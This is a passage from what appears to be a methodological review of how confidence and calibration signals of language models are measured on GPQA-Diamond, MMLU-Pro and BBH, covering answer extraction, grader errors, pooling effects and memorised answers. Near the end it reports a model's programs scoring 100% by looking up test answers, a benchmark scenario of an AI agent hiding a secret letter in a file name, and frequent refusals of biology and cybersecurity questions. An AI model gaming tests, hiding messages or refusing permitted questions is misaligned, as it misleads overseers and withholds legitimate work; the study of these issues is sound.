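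The model's knowledge is the same in every row. With more options, fewer guesses succeed, which improves AUROC and the Brier score but worsens selective accuracy. A study that reports only AUROC and one that reports only selective accuracy could therefore lead to opposite conclusions about which benchmark the signal works better on.

The number of answer options affects the best possible AUROC more when the model guesses more often. If it guesses on 80% of the questions, the best possible AUROC is 0.67 with two options, 0.75 with four and 0.86 with ten. If it guesses on 10%, all three values are at least 0.97.

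A model that states 0.5 confidence whenever it guesses is perfectly calibrated on yes-or-no questions. If it guesses on 40% of questions, doing the same gives an ECE of 0.10 with four options and 0.16 with ten. This matters in practice because models rarely state confidence below 0.5, as Wang and colleagues found on mathematics problems.

Models seldom guess evenly among all the options. If a model can rule out two of four options and guesses between the other two, its calibrated confidence is 0.5 rather than 0.25. MMLU-Pro may effectively have fewer than ten options if some of the wrong options that GPT-4-Turbo added are easy to rule out.

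Even so, guessing can produce differences about as large as those in published results. SELFDOUBT's average AUROC was 0.82 on MMLU-Pro and 0.77 on GPQA-Diamond, a difference of 0.05. In the table, going from four options to ten raises the AUROC by 0.04, even though the signal's quality stays the same.

### Difficulty

Models tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* tested this with 11 models on six question sets. The table compares four of the models on SciQ, a set of science questions, and LSAT-AR, logic puzzles from the US law school admission test.

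| Model | Questions | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Confidence minus accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | SciQ | 96.9% | 92.0% | −0.05 | 0.05 |
| GPT-4o | LSAT-AR | 36.0% | 85.6% | +0.50 | 0.50 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | SciQ | 95.4% | 94.7% | −0.01 | 0.04 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | LSAT-AR | 38.4% | 89.5% | +0.51 | 0.52 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | SciQ | 97.3% | 92.5% | −0.05 | 0.05 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | LSAT-AR | 41.9% | 80.9% | +0.39 | 0.39 |
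| Gemini 2.5 Pro | SciQ | 97.6% | 95.4% | −0.02 | 0.03 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | LSAT-AR | 96.5% | 98.0% | +0.01 | 0.01 |

GPT-4o's accuracy was 61 points lower on LSAT-AR than on SciQ, but its mean confidence was only 6 points lower. Its ECE was ten times as high on LSAT-AR, almost entirely because it got more questions wrong. The LSAT-AR results cover only 86 questions, but gaps of 40 to 50 points are far too large to be due to chance.

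Gemini 2.5 Pro had no such problem on LSAT-AR because the puzzles weren't hard for it; difficulty depends on the model as well as the questions. The model was less well calibrated on BoolQ, a set of true-or-false questions, where its mean confidence was 99.4%, its accuracy 84.9% and its ECE 0.15.

Comparing ECE across benchmarks mostly compares accuracy. Suppose a model's mean confidence is always 0.70 plus a fifth of its accuracy. On a benchmark where it gets 95% right, its mean confidence is 0.89 and it is underconfident by 0.06. On one where it gets 60% right, its mean confidence is 0.82 and it is overconfident by 0.22. If the calibration errors within each benchmark all go in the same direction, the ECEs are 0.06 and 0.22. The model's confidence follows the same rule on both benchmarks, so the difference in ECE comes from the difference in accuracy.

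The paper also includes LifeEval, a test that varies the difficulty while keeping the task the same. The model estimates the age at which a person of a given sex and current age will die, then states how likely the estimate is to be within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. Official life tables supply the real probability. The models' mean confidence was 34.2% for the 1-year range, where the real probability was 9.6%, and 80.5% for the 20-year range, where the real probability was 92.0%.

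To measure how much each model's overconfidence grew with difficulty, the paper fitted a line relating the two. A slope near 1 means that confidence barely moves as the questions get harder, and a slope near 0 means that it falls about as fast as accuracy. The average slope was 0.73 for the six models without special training in reasoning and 0.17 for the five reasoning models. Claude Haiku 3 had a slope of almost exactly 1.

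Some of the reasoning models' advantage may come from memory. An automated check found strong evidence in over 70% of DeepSeek-R1's responses that the model had used specific figures from the life tables. But memory can't be the full explanation, since Claude Sonnet 3.7 had a slope of 0.18 and the check found such evidence in only one of its responses.

A benchmark's makers can also create overconfidence by how they choose its questions. Suppose a model answers 100 questions with a confidence of 0.8 and gets 80 right, so it is perfectly calibrated on that set. If the makers then drop half of the questions it got right, it is correct on 40 of the remaining 60 and overconfident by 0.13.

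MMLU-Pro and BBH both used filters of this kind, which removed questions or tasks that earlier models handled well. Current models don't make the same mistakes as those earlier models, so the effect on them should be weaker than in the example. It should also be weaker on GPQA, whose questions were filtered by how well people answered them.

An evaluator can plot a model's mean confidence against its accuracy for each of BBH's 27 files or MMLU-Pro's 14 subjects, instead of comparing ECEs. If the points rise along the diagonal, the model is less confident on harder files or subjects. If they form a flat line, its ECE on any benchmark will depend mainly on its accuracy there.

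### Pooling different tasks

Suppose an evaluator pools two benchmarks of equal size. The model gets 95% right on the first and 60% on the second, and the confidence it attaches to each answer equals its accuracy on that benchmark. Within each benchmark, all the confidences are tied, so the AUROC is 0.5. In the pooled set, 61% of the correct answers come from the easier benchmark but only 11% of the incorrect ones do. The pooled AUROC is therefore:

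0.5 + (0.61 − 0.11)/2 = 0.75

The confidence only indicates which benchmark a question came from, yet it looks perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of zero, and reasonably good at detecting errors. It could help a system decide which kinds of question to pass to a person, but it can't help find the wrong answers within either benchmark.

BBH is itself a pool of tasks. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (2025), which introduces a harder successor to BBH, notes that the best models get nearly perfect scores on many BBH tasks. Suppose BBH's 27 files were the same size, and a model got 98% right on 20 of them and 70% on the other seven. A signal that only identified which of these two groups a question came from would have an AUROC of 0.82. SELFDOUBT's average AUROC on BBH was 0.78, which alone doesn't show that SELFDOUBT can find errors within a task.

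Pooling tasks can also make a good signal look worse than it is. Suppose the signal is 0.9 for correct answers and 0.8 for incorrect ones on one task, and 0.7 and 0.6 on another. It ranks answers perfectly within each task. But if the tasks have the same size and accuracy, the pooled AUROC is only 0.75, because correct answers to the second task rank below incorrect answers to the first. A pooled AUROC of 0.75 can therefore come from a signal that is useless within each task or from one that is perfect within each task.

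Mixing different tasks in one benchmark is likely to make trace length a less reliable measure of confidence, since some tasks need longer traces than others even when the model makes no mistakes. For six of the seven models that Pandey and colleagues tested, trace length had its lowest AUROC on BBH. Across those six, its AUROC averaged 0.62 on BBH and 0.77 on GPQA-Diamond. Differences between BBH's tasks could explain this gap, but the paper's results can't confirm that because they include only one AUROC per model for all of BBH.

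MMLU-Pro has the same problem because its subjects come from different sources and need different kinds of reasoning. An engineering calculation usually needs more steps than a history question. If a model is also less accurate in engineering, trace length will look like a good signal of correctness across the whole benchmark, even if it is useless within each subject. Pooling subjects can also hide miscalibration, as in the earlier example with physics and chemistry.

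Pooling answers from different models has similar effects. In Pandey and colleagues' study, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Grok 4.1 Fast supplied 29% of all answers but 60% of those without hedging words in their traces. They are also stronger than some of the other models, scoring 85.6% and 84.3% in Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* (2026), compared with 68.9% for GPT-OSS 20B. The higher accuracy of answers without hedging therefore partly reflects which models wrote them. A fair test would compare the accuracy of each model's answers without hedging with that model's overall accuracy.

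Evaluators should report results for each BBH task and each MMLU-Pro subject. If they also want a single number, they can calculate an AUROC that compares correct and incorrect answers only within the same task. This AUROC is 0.5 in the first example and 1 in the example where pooling hid a perfect signal.

This method also works with small samples. A sample of 300 BBH questions spread evenly over the 27 files has about 11 questions per file, and a model with 90% accuracy makes about one mistake in each. That is far too few mistakes to estimate an AUROC for each file, but the method can still combine the within-task pairs from all the files.

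A baseline that uses only the task name is another useful check. The evaluator measures the model's accuracy on each task using some of the questions, then assigns that accuracy as the confidence score for every remaining question in the task. A proposed confidence signal should beat this baseline before anyone concludes that it detects mistakes in individual answers.

An average over BBH depends on whether it gives equal weight to each question or to each task. The object-swapping and logical-deduction tasks have three files each and together make up 1,500 of the 6,511 questions. These two tasks get 23% of the weight if every question counts equally, but only about 9% if each of the 23 tasks does.

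### How many errors are left

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has the best GPQA-Diamond score on Artificial Analysis' leaderboard, 96.3%. That leaves about seven wrong answers out of 198, some of which may be mistakes in the answer key. If a system kept the 80% of GPT-6 Astra's answers ranked highest by confidence, about 96.3% of them would be correct on average with a useless confidence signal, and all of them with a perfect one. That range is less than four percentage points, and each error among the kept answers changes the result by 0.6 points.

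Evaluators have started to retire GPQA-Diamond. Vals AI has archived it and no longer runs it on new models. On 4 September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed it from the Intelligence Index, its combined score for language models, but still publishes GPQA-Diamond results separately. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) had already called GPQA "clearly saturated" in May.

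MMLU-Pro was dropped from the same index in January 2026, in an overhaul that VentureBeat covered. The highest score in Artificial Analysis' *MMLU-Pro Benchmark* is 89.8%, by Gemini 3 Pro Preview, a model from November 2025. Newer models would probably score higher, but the benchmark is so large that 89.8% accuracy leaves about 1,230 wrong answers, and 95% would leave about 600.

Current BBH scores are harder to establish because the main leaderboards now use other tests. According to LabIndex, a small directory of benchmarks, frontier models were scoring above 90% on BBH when its successor appeared in 2025. At 90%, a model would get about 650 of the 6,511 questions wrong. Since many tasks are nearly solved, most of those errors probably come from a few tasks, which would make the pooling problem worse.

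| Benchmark | Highest score found | Wrong answers at that score |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | 96.3% (GPT-6 Astra) | About 7 of 198 |
| MMLU-Pro | 89.8% (Gemini 3 Pro Preview) | About 1,230 of 12,032 |
| BBH | Above 90% (frontier models in early 2025) | At most about 650 of 6,511 |

GPQA-Diamond is still useful for weaker models. The next table uses Vals AI's scores to estimate how many errors each model makes on the 198 questions. The last column gives the 95% margin of error for a signal with an AUROC of 0.75, calculated with the more conservative version of Hanley and McNeil's formula.

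| Model | GPQA-Diamond accuracy | Wrong answers | Margin of error for an AUROC of 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 95.5% | 9 | ±0.19 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 93.4% | 13 | ±0.16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 85.6% | 28 | ±0.11 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 78.5% | 42 | ±0.09 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 68.9% | 61 | ±0.08 |
| GPT-4o (November 2024) | 53.8% | 91 | ±0.07 |

A reasonable minimum for measuring one confidence signal on GPQA-Diamond is about 40 errors, which means the model's accuracy can be at most about 80%. Of the 138 entries on Vals AI's list, 68 score below 80%, mostly older or smaller models and models running without reasoning. Another 26 score above 90%, so they make fewer than 20 errors each. Even 40 errors will often be too few to distinguish two signals whose AUROCs differ by 0.05, although testing both on the same answers helps.

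Only MMLU-Pro clearly produces enough errors to measure a frontier model's calibration, and only if the evaluator uses most or all of its questions. At 90% accuracy, a sample of 300 questions would contain only about 30 errors. BBH may also produce enough, but the evaluator should first check which tasks the errors come from. For models at the level of GPT-OSS 20B, all three benchmarks still produce enough errors.

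Running GPQA-Diamond several times produces more wrong answers but may not add much information. If GPT-6 Astra misses the same seven questions in all four attempts, the evaluator has 28 wrong answers but only seven different questions on which the confidence signal could fail.

Evaluators can also get more errors by switching reasoning off. On Vals AI's list, Grok 4.1 Fast scores 84.3% with reasoning and 65.2% without it, so switching it off more than doubles the number of errors. But the result then describes a different system, and signals based on the reasoning trace can't be tested. Keeping only the questions a model gets wrong most often has the selection problem described above, so an evaluator who wants a harder subset should choose it using other models' answers.

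Refusals can also change the error count. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* describes frequent refusals, especially on biology and cybersecurity questions. Vals AI passed the refused questions to Claude Opus 4.8, and the two models together scored 93.18% on GPQA-Diamond. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, puts the score at 55.56% if refusals count as failures. Opus 4.8 therefore correctly answered more than a third of the questions, so a confidence signal tested on this run would rank answers from two different models.

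### Successor benchmarks

*BIG-Bench Extra Hard* replaces each BBH task with a harder one. When it came out, the best general-purpose model scored 9.8% and the best reasoning model 44.8%. By 2026, Gemma 4 31B led LLM Stats' *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* leaderboard with 74.4%. The leaderboard covers only nine models, so the strongest commercial models may do considerably better.

These scores may not be directly comparable. LLM Stats describes the launch scores as average accuracy, but LabIndex describes them as harmonic means over the tasks, which give much more weight to the worst results. A model with 90% on one task and 10% on another has an ordinary average of 50% but a harmonic mean of 18%. Measuring calibration requires the ordinary accuracy, because a harmonic mean can't be compared with mean confidence.

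Harder benchmarks may not stay hard for long. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that tests meant to challenge models for years are now saturated within months. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems.

Epoch AI recommends giving up at least one feature of the classic format: text-only questions, short tasks, easy marking, or problems that human experts can still do better. Calibration research depends heavily on easy marking, so it would do better to give up one of the others. Epoch AI tested one such option by showing models the parts of a piece of IKEA furniture and asking which step of the instructions first used each part. The best models got about 40% right, and the answers were still easy to check.

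The Intelligence Index has moved mostly towards long practical tasks. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists nine tests in the current index, none of them multiple-choice. Several have too few tasks for a detailed calibration study. GDP.pdf, for example, has 100 tasks based on long professional documents, and an answer passes only if it meets every criterion. GPT-6 Astra had the top score in September 2026, at 33.2%. That is about 33 passes and 67 failures, so the margin of error for an AUROC of 0.75 would be about ±0.11, the same as for Claude Sonnet 4.6 on GPQA-Diamond.

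Some of the other tests don't produce a right-or-wrong result. AA-Briefcase consists of office work spread over several simulated weeks, and its headline score depends partly on which of two models' work is judged better. A confidence of 0.8 that an answer is correct has no clear meaning for that score, although an evaluator could instead ask the model for the probability that its work meets each pass-or-fail criterion.

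Two tests in the index are closer to what calibration research needs. AA-Omniscience has 3,000 questions and scores hallucination separately from accuracy. HLE-Diamond is a revised set of 1,000 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, half testing reasoning and half knowledge. On the original 2,500 questions, Claude Fable 5 set a record at the time with 53%, which left many errors to rank. Both tests use open answers, which almost eliminates lucky guesses but makes marking harder than comparing letters. For HLE-Diamond, a second language model checks whether each answer matches the key.

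## Marking answers right or wrong

Comparing answer letters is easier than judging open answers, but an evaluator first has to find the letter in the model's text. A mistake at this step can make the correctness label wrong even when the answer key is right, and calibration scores and AUROC both depend on these labels.

### Finding the letter

Most evaluation programs search the reply for fixed phrases. According to *ABCD* (2026), the standard MMLU-Pro code first searches for "answer is" followed by a letter from A to J, then for "Answer:" followed by a letter. If both searches fail, it takes the last standalone capital letter from A to J. That letter could be the pronoun "I", so a reply ending in "I would need more data" would count as choosing option I.

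Reasoning models make the final answer harder to find because they often correct themselves. If a model first answers B, finds a mistake and settles on C, a rule that takes the first match records B. The model's stated confidence refers to C, but the evaluator compares it with whether B is correct. *Why Do Multilingual Reasoning Gaps Emerge in Reasoning Language Models?* (2025) takes the last match on a multilingual version of MMLU-Pro, and has a small language model read the reply if no phrase matches.

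These rules work well when models follow the requested format. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) checked 200 replies by hand and found that its program had extracted the answer correctly from 98.5% of them. In *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* (2026), only 1.5% of 345,600 multiple-choice replies had no readable option.

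Search patterns can also fail badly. In *BERT-as-a-Judge*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026) asked 36 open models to end their replies with "Final answer:" and compared the labels from search patterns with reference labels from a large language model, which agreed with human judgments 97.5% of the time. The search patterns agreed with the reference labels on 88.7% of MMLU-Pro answers but only 68.0% of GPQA answers. On GPQA, they were probably no better than marking every answer wrong, because BLEURT, a text-similarity measure, also reached 68.0% there, and its results on the other benchmarks look like those of a grader that marks nearly everything wrong.

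In most of these errors, the program found the phrase "Final answer:", but the text after it didn't exactly match the key, as would happen if a model wrote "C) double" instead of "C". Qwen3 32B's accuracy on the multiple-choice benchmarks was 23.8 points too low, and missing phrases explain only 0.5 points of that. As a result, Qwen3 32B fell about 18 places in the ranking of 36 models, while the four Gemma 3 models' accuracy changed by at most 0.3 points. A more tolerant pattern would probably have prevented most of these errors.

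### Replies without a readable answer

A model may run out of tokens before it answers. *The Metanym Game* (Nordfors, 2026) ran GPQA-Diamond on 12 models to check a new benchmark against it, with their separate reasoning mode off and replies limited to 2,048 tokens. Gemini 3.1 Pro still wrote long derivations, and 103 of its 198 replies had no readable answer. Rerunning those 103 questions with a limit of 8,192 tokens left 13 without a readable answer.

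Nordfors also rescored the replies counting only explicit final answers. The table shows how much Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy depends on these choices.

| Marking rule | Correct answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048-token limit, unreadable replies count as wrong | 82 of 198 | 41.4% |
| Higher limit on the second attempt, unreadable replies count as wrong | 160 of 198 | 80.8% |
| Same replies, only explicit final answers count | 153 of 198 | 77.3% |
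| Same replies, unreadable ones left out | 160 of 185 | 86.5% |

The stricter rule also lowered GPT-4.1 mini's score from 63.1% to 60.1% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 72.2% to 70.7%, but didn't affect the other nine models. Claude Opus 4.5 stayed at 78.8% and replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro at the top of the ranking.

A token limit can make an uninformative confidence signal appear to predict correctness well. Under the original limit, 103 of Gemini 3.1 Pro's replies were cut off and counted as wrong. On a second attempt at these questions, it gave 90 readable answers and got 87% of them right, compared with 86% of its first 95 readable answers, so it was no more likely to get questions with long replies wrong. If all 103 cut-off replies reached the limit, a signal that ranks shorter replies higher would have had an AUROC of about 0.94 under the original marking, even if it had no relation to correctness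 among the other replies.

A cut-off reply also lacks a stated confidence if the prompt asks for one at the end. Leaving such replies out makes a model look better if they come from questions it couldn't solve. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) excluded the 1.3% of replies its program couldn't read, on the grounds that they were genuine failures by the models. Almost half of these replies gave contradictory answers, and about a fifth repeated characters endlessly. If the models failed, counting the replies as wrong seems more justified than excluding them. An evaluator should at least report how many replies were unreadable, and give the scores both with them excluded and with them counted as wrong.

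### Free answers and model graders

About 1,000 of BBH's 6,511 questions require a free-form answer, which a program usually compares with the key character by character. A correct answer can then be marked wrong because the model separated sorted words with commas where the key has spaces, or wrote out a whole bracket sequence when the key lists only the closing brackets.

Programs therefore clean up answers before comparing them. *Self-Correcting Large Language Models* (2025) removes formatting marks, ignores capitalization and differences in quotation marks or brackets, and accepts "A" where the key has "(A)". The cleaning rules must vary by task, because brackets are irrelevant around an option letter but are the whole answer in BBH's bracket task. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025) describes a widely available program that misreads numbers in French and German replies because it assumes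 a decimal point.

The main alternative is to have a language model compare the answer with the key. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues also trained a much smaller model, BERT-as-a-Judge, for this task. The table gives each method's agreement with the reference labels, including on MATH, a set of competition problems with free-form answers.

| Grader | GPQA | MMLU-Pro | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search patterns | 68.0% | 88.7% | 73.3% |
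| Qwen3 0.6B | 65.9% | 56.9% | 58.7% |
| Qwen3 14B | 95.3% | 97.0% | 93.6% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 92.5% | 96.1% | 94.1% |
| BERT-as-a-Judge | 93.5% | 96.4% | 93.7% |

Larger graders clearly beat the search patterns, and letting them reason before grading did not help. The reference labels also came from a language model, so the graders may make some of the same mistakes.

Matching option letters can be a better way to mark multiple-choice answers than using a model grader. The *Disentangling* study compared its grader with human labels and found that the grader accepted too many wrong multiple-choice answers, so it switched to letter matching for those questions and kept the grader for free-form answers.

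### How marking errors change the scores

Marking errors that have nothing to do with a signal pull its AUROC towards 0.5. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, derive a formula for this, which simplifies to:

measured AUROC = 0.5 + (true AUROC − 0.5) × (u + v − 1)

Here u is the share of answers marked correct that are correct, and v is the share of answers marked incorrect that are incorrect. The last factor is the same for every signal, so marking errors shrink the differences between signals but don't change their order, except by chance.

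Labeling errors lower the measured AUROC more for accurate models. Suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 answers right, and the program mislabels 5% of the right answers and 5% of the wrong ones. It marks 140 answers as incorrect, but 45 of those are correct, so v is only 0.68. A signal with a true AUROC of 0.80 then scores 0.70. If the model had got 600 right, the signal would score 0.77.

*Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) gives a simpler formula for the measured AUROC when answers are marked incorrectly at a random rate p: true AUROC × (1 − 2p) + p. The formula is exact only when half the answers are correct, so it understates how much marking errors lower the measured AUROC for strong models.

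Marking errors distort calibration scores when they go mostly in one direction, as when a grading program fails to recognise correct answers. If a model is perfectly calibrated at 90% accuracy and the program marks 5% of its correct answers wrong, the model will look overconfident by 4.5 percentage points.

### Correcting the marks by hand

In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (September 2026), Meyer, Rossi and colleagues tested the stated confidence of DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 on 100 general-knowledge questions from TriviaQA. A program compared each answer with a list of accepted versions, and the researchers then checked every answer it had marked wrong.

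Four of DeepSeek's 14 supposed errors turned out to be correct answers, as did three of Sonnet's 12. For example, the program had rejected "Hazell" because the answer key listed "James Hazell". In one case the key was wrong. A disputed question that both models had supposedly got wrong was also dropped.

Correcting the labels and dropping one question raised measured accuracy from 86% to 90.9% for DeepSeek and from 88% to 91.9% for Sonnet. The corrected labels account for four percentage points of DeepSeek's gain and three of Sonnet's, and the dropped question accounts for the rest. Confidence did not rise with accuracy, so apparent overconfidence fell by roughly 0.05 for DeepSeek and 0.04 for Sonnet. After correction, their ECEs were 0.029 and 0.048, so the effect of the marking errors was about as large as the calibration error the study was trying to measure.

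The check covered only answers marked wrong, so it could find correct answers among them but not wrong answers that had been marked right. The corrected accuracies may therefore be slightly too high.

After the correction, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.956 for DeepSeek and 0.937 for Sonnet. Agreement with three further attempts had AUROCs of only 0.765 and 0.790, partly because all three attempts repeated four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Sonnet's eight. With so few errors, these figures are imprecise. Stated confidence also varied with the wording of the question. When Meyer and colleagues used equivalent prompts to ask for confidence in the same answers, between 4% and 9% of the answers crossed a threshold of 0.8.

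The study also had Claude Sonnet 5 grade 100 biographical claims against Wikipedia articles. The model marked 20 as contradicted, but a manual check overturned 15 of those verdicts. Any confidence signal tested on the uncorrected labels would have looked poor at detecting false claims, because most of the claims marked as contradicted weren't false.

### When the signal and the marking share a bias

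Suppose the question is which planet is the largest, the answer key is "Jupiter", and a model replies "The largest planet in the Solar System is Jupiter". ROUGE-L, a common measure of word overlap, scores this reply 0.2 because eight of its nine words are not in the key. An evaluator using the usual threshold of 0.5 marks the reply wrong.

Some confidence signals also favour short answers. The probability of an answer is the product of its token probabilities, which are below 1, so it tends to fall as the answer gets longer. When a long, correct answer is marked wrong, its low probability makes the signal look better at detecting errors than it is. Santilli and colleagues call this mutual bias, meaning that the same factor affects both the signal and the marking errors.

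Mutual bias can change which method looks best. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 answers right. Half of the correct answers and half of the incorrect ones are long, and the marking wrongly rejects a quarter of the long correct answers. The table compares a signal that only gives higher confidence to short answers with a useful signal unrelated to length.

| Signal | True AUROC | Measured AUROC |
|---|---|---|
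| Prefers short answers, otherwise useless | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| Useful, unrelated to length | 0.65 | 0.60 |

Santilli and colleagues tested this with eight uncertainty methods, four models, four sets of short-answer questions and seven ways of marking answers. To check the marking methods, they had four people label each of 450 answers. Language-model graders agreed most closely with the human labels. Measures of word overlap often did poorly, and their results depended heavily on the threshold chosen.

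The ranking of the methods depended on how the answers were marked. Using answer length as a signal was competitive under the measures based on word overlap or text similarity, but came last under the language-model graders. Some published successes of answer probability as a signal may therefore partly reflect how the studies marked the answers.

Ielanskyi and colleagues show how much a researcher can favour one method by choosing how answers are marked. They compared 14 signals and counted how often each ranked in the top three, first using an average over several language-model graders and then using whichever marking suited the signal best. Perplexity, which is based on the average log-probability per token, rose from 12.5% to 44.4%, and answer length rose from 31.2% to 56.2%. Some increase is expected, because choosing the most favourable marking rarely hurts, but increases this large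 could easily make a mediocre method look like the best one.

They recommend computing AUROC separately with several graders and averaging the results. With one grader, the standard deviation of a method's score could reach 0.04, and using four roughly halved it. They also recommend tasks that a program can check exactly, such as code and some mathematics. A grader from the same model family as the model under test needs particular care, because a language model may both give a wrong answer with high confidence and mark that answer correct.

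The main form of this bias disappears when answers are multiple-choice letters, because every letter has the same length and a program can compare it exactly with the key. Trace length can still affect both the signal and the marking when a reply reaches the token limit, as in the Gemini example. Studies that use trace length as a signal should therefore report how many replies reached the limit.

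Mutual bias is more likely with BBH's free answers, even under exact matching. A list of 15 sorted words has more places for a formatting mismatch than a list of three, and its total probability is usually lower too. Careful cleaning of the answers should reduce this bias.

### Right answers from faulty reasoning

A correct answer can follow a faulty trace even when it isn't a lucky guess. The trace may contain two errors that cancel out, or the model may reach the right answer early and then generate an unsound justification for it.

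*When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) examined 10,734 traces from three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on science, arithmetic and general-knowledge questions. Depending on the model, 50% to 69% of the correct answers came with flawed reasoning. The study counted reasoning as flawed if it scored below 0.8 on its scale of reasoning quality, so that share may include many minor flaws.

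Reasoning models seem to take fewer illogical shortcuts to correct answers. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for clearly illogical shortcuts in correct solutions to 215 mathematics problems. It compared three pairs of similar models, and in each pair the model trained to reason took fewer shortcuts than the one without that training.

*LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (2023) has the closest data to BBH. It used prompts adapted from BBH to collect traces from PaLM 2, an older Google model, on five BIG-Bench tasks, and recorded where the first mistake in each trace occurred. An evaluator could use such traces to check whether a signal responds to the mistake itself or only to a wrong final answer.

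A confidence signal that tracks reasoning quality looks worse when some correct answers rest on faulty reasoning. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right, but only 40 of its correct answers rest on sound reasoning. A perfect detector of faulty reasoning would give the same low score to the other 40 correct answers and all 20 wrong ones, so its AUROC for predicting correctness would be only 0.75. If users need sound reasoning as well as correct answers, the evaluator has to label the reasoning separately.

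### Remembered answers

GPQA, BBH and MMLU-Pro are public, so a model may have been trained on their questions and answers. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) measured how much this can raise scores. It trained one copy of Qwen2.5-7B on 15,000 ordinary examples and another on 10,000 ordinary examples plus six benchmarks, including GPQA-Diamond, each included three times. The second copy scored 10.8 points higher on average. On GPQA-Diamond, it also scored higher than a copy trained on 1.2 million ordinary examples.

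This was deliberate training on the test questions, so it doesn't show how much commercial models remember. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) tested Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 more directly. It had them reconstruct hidden answer options from MMLU-Pro's machine-learning questions, on the reasoning that a model can't deduce the exact wording of a wrong option. The test isn't conclusive, since options sometimes follow a pattern. The paper suggests this is why models could reconstruct some options even from its own newly written questions.

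Memorizing a question also affects a model's confidence directly, and several methods for detecting memorized questions depend on this. *MMBench-Live* (2026) checks whether a model is more confident on the original question than on a paraphrase. *Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026) places other questions from the same benchmark before the one being tested, which usually raises the probability a model gives to the text of an unfamiliar question but lowers it for a memorized one.

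Remembered answers can make a signal look more useful than it would be on new questions. Suppose a model remembers the answers to 40 of 100 questions and gets 70% of the other 60 right. A signal that is high only for remembered answers would have an AUROC of 0.74 on this benchmark. On questions the model had never seen, the signal would never be high, so its AUROC would be 0.5. Sampling agreement and log-probabilities are both vulnerable to this problem, because a model tends to give a remembered answer consistently and with high probability.

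To check whether remembered life-table figures affected its results on LifeEval, a test about life expectancy, *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* repeated its analysis on the 4,188 responses that showed no sign of them. The main results held, but only 35 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 751 responses remained, too few for a reliable estimate for that model.

### ProbabilityBench: scoring against known probabilities

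A single 0-or-1 label reveals little about a confidence value, so for *ProbabilityBench*, Dai, Tang and colleagues (2026) invented cases whose exact probabilities they can calculate. Each case is a short memo from one of three simulations, which model whether a journal accepts a paper, whether a company defaults on its debt, and whether an AI agent has hidden a secret letter in a file name.

In the third setting, the agent hides the letter half the time, always at a position that depends on the type of report. Otherwise, the letter at that position is random. Suppose the memo says that the secret letter is one of eight, and the letter at the relevant position is among them. The chance of seeing that particular letter is 1/8 if the agent hid the secret and 1/26 if it did not. The probability that the agent hid it is therefore:

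(1/8) / (1/8 + 1/26) = 26/34 ≈ 0.765

The other two settings work on the same principle. A fixed rule determines the outcome from a set of factors, and the memo leaves some of those factors out. The exact chance of each outcome is the sum of the probabilities of the hidden possibilities that lead to it.

Dai and colleagues score a stated probability q against the true probability p with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

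KL = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

The score is zero only when q equals p. In the example, stating 0.9 instead of 0.765 gives 0.077. The score needs no bins and does not depend on which outcome occurred.

Uncertainty on ProbabilityBench comes from withheld facts that would settle the outcome, whereas a GPQA-Diamond question contains everything a perfect reasoner with the right knowledge would need. No formula gives the probability that a particular model will answer such a question wrongly, so this method can't replace correctness labels on the three reasoning benchmarks.

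The main comparison covered 16 models, each given 25 example memos with their outcomes. Eight were decision models, which are built to return a probability directly, and eight were ordinary language models. GPT-5.6 Terra had the lowest average KL divergence for paper acceptance, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the lowest in the other two settings. Decision models mostly offered the best accuracy for their price.

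More examples did not always help. For paper acceptance, going from no examples to 50 reduced divergence from 0.248 to 0.203 for Jev, a decision model, but raised it from 0.199 to 0.411 for GPT-5.6 Luna.

In another experiment, GPT-5.6 Luna wrote programs to predict the outcomes, sometimes with access to the test answers. Programs with that access often scored 100% by looking the answers up, and ordinary 0-or-1 marks would have given the copied answers full credit. When scored against the true probabilities, however, these programs had an average accuracy below the best achievable from the memos.

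Dai and colleagues also used the benchmark to test a calibration measure that groups predictions into bins, as ECE does, but also checks subgroups of cases. Even with the true probabilities, the measure had the same kind of upward bias as ECE, and the bias shrank as the sample grew.

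## Errors in the answer keys

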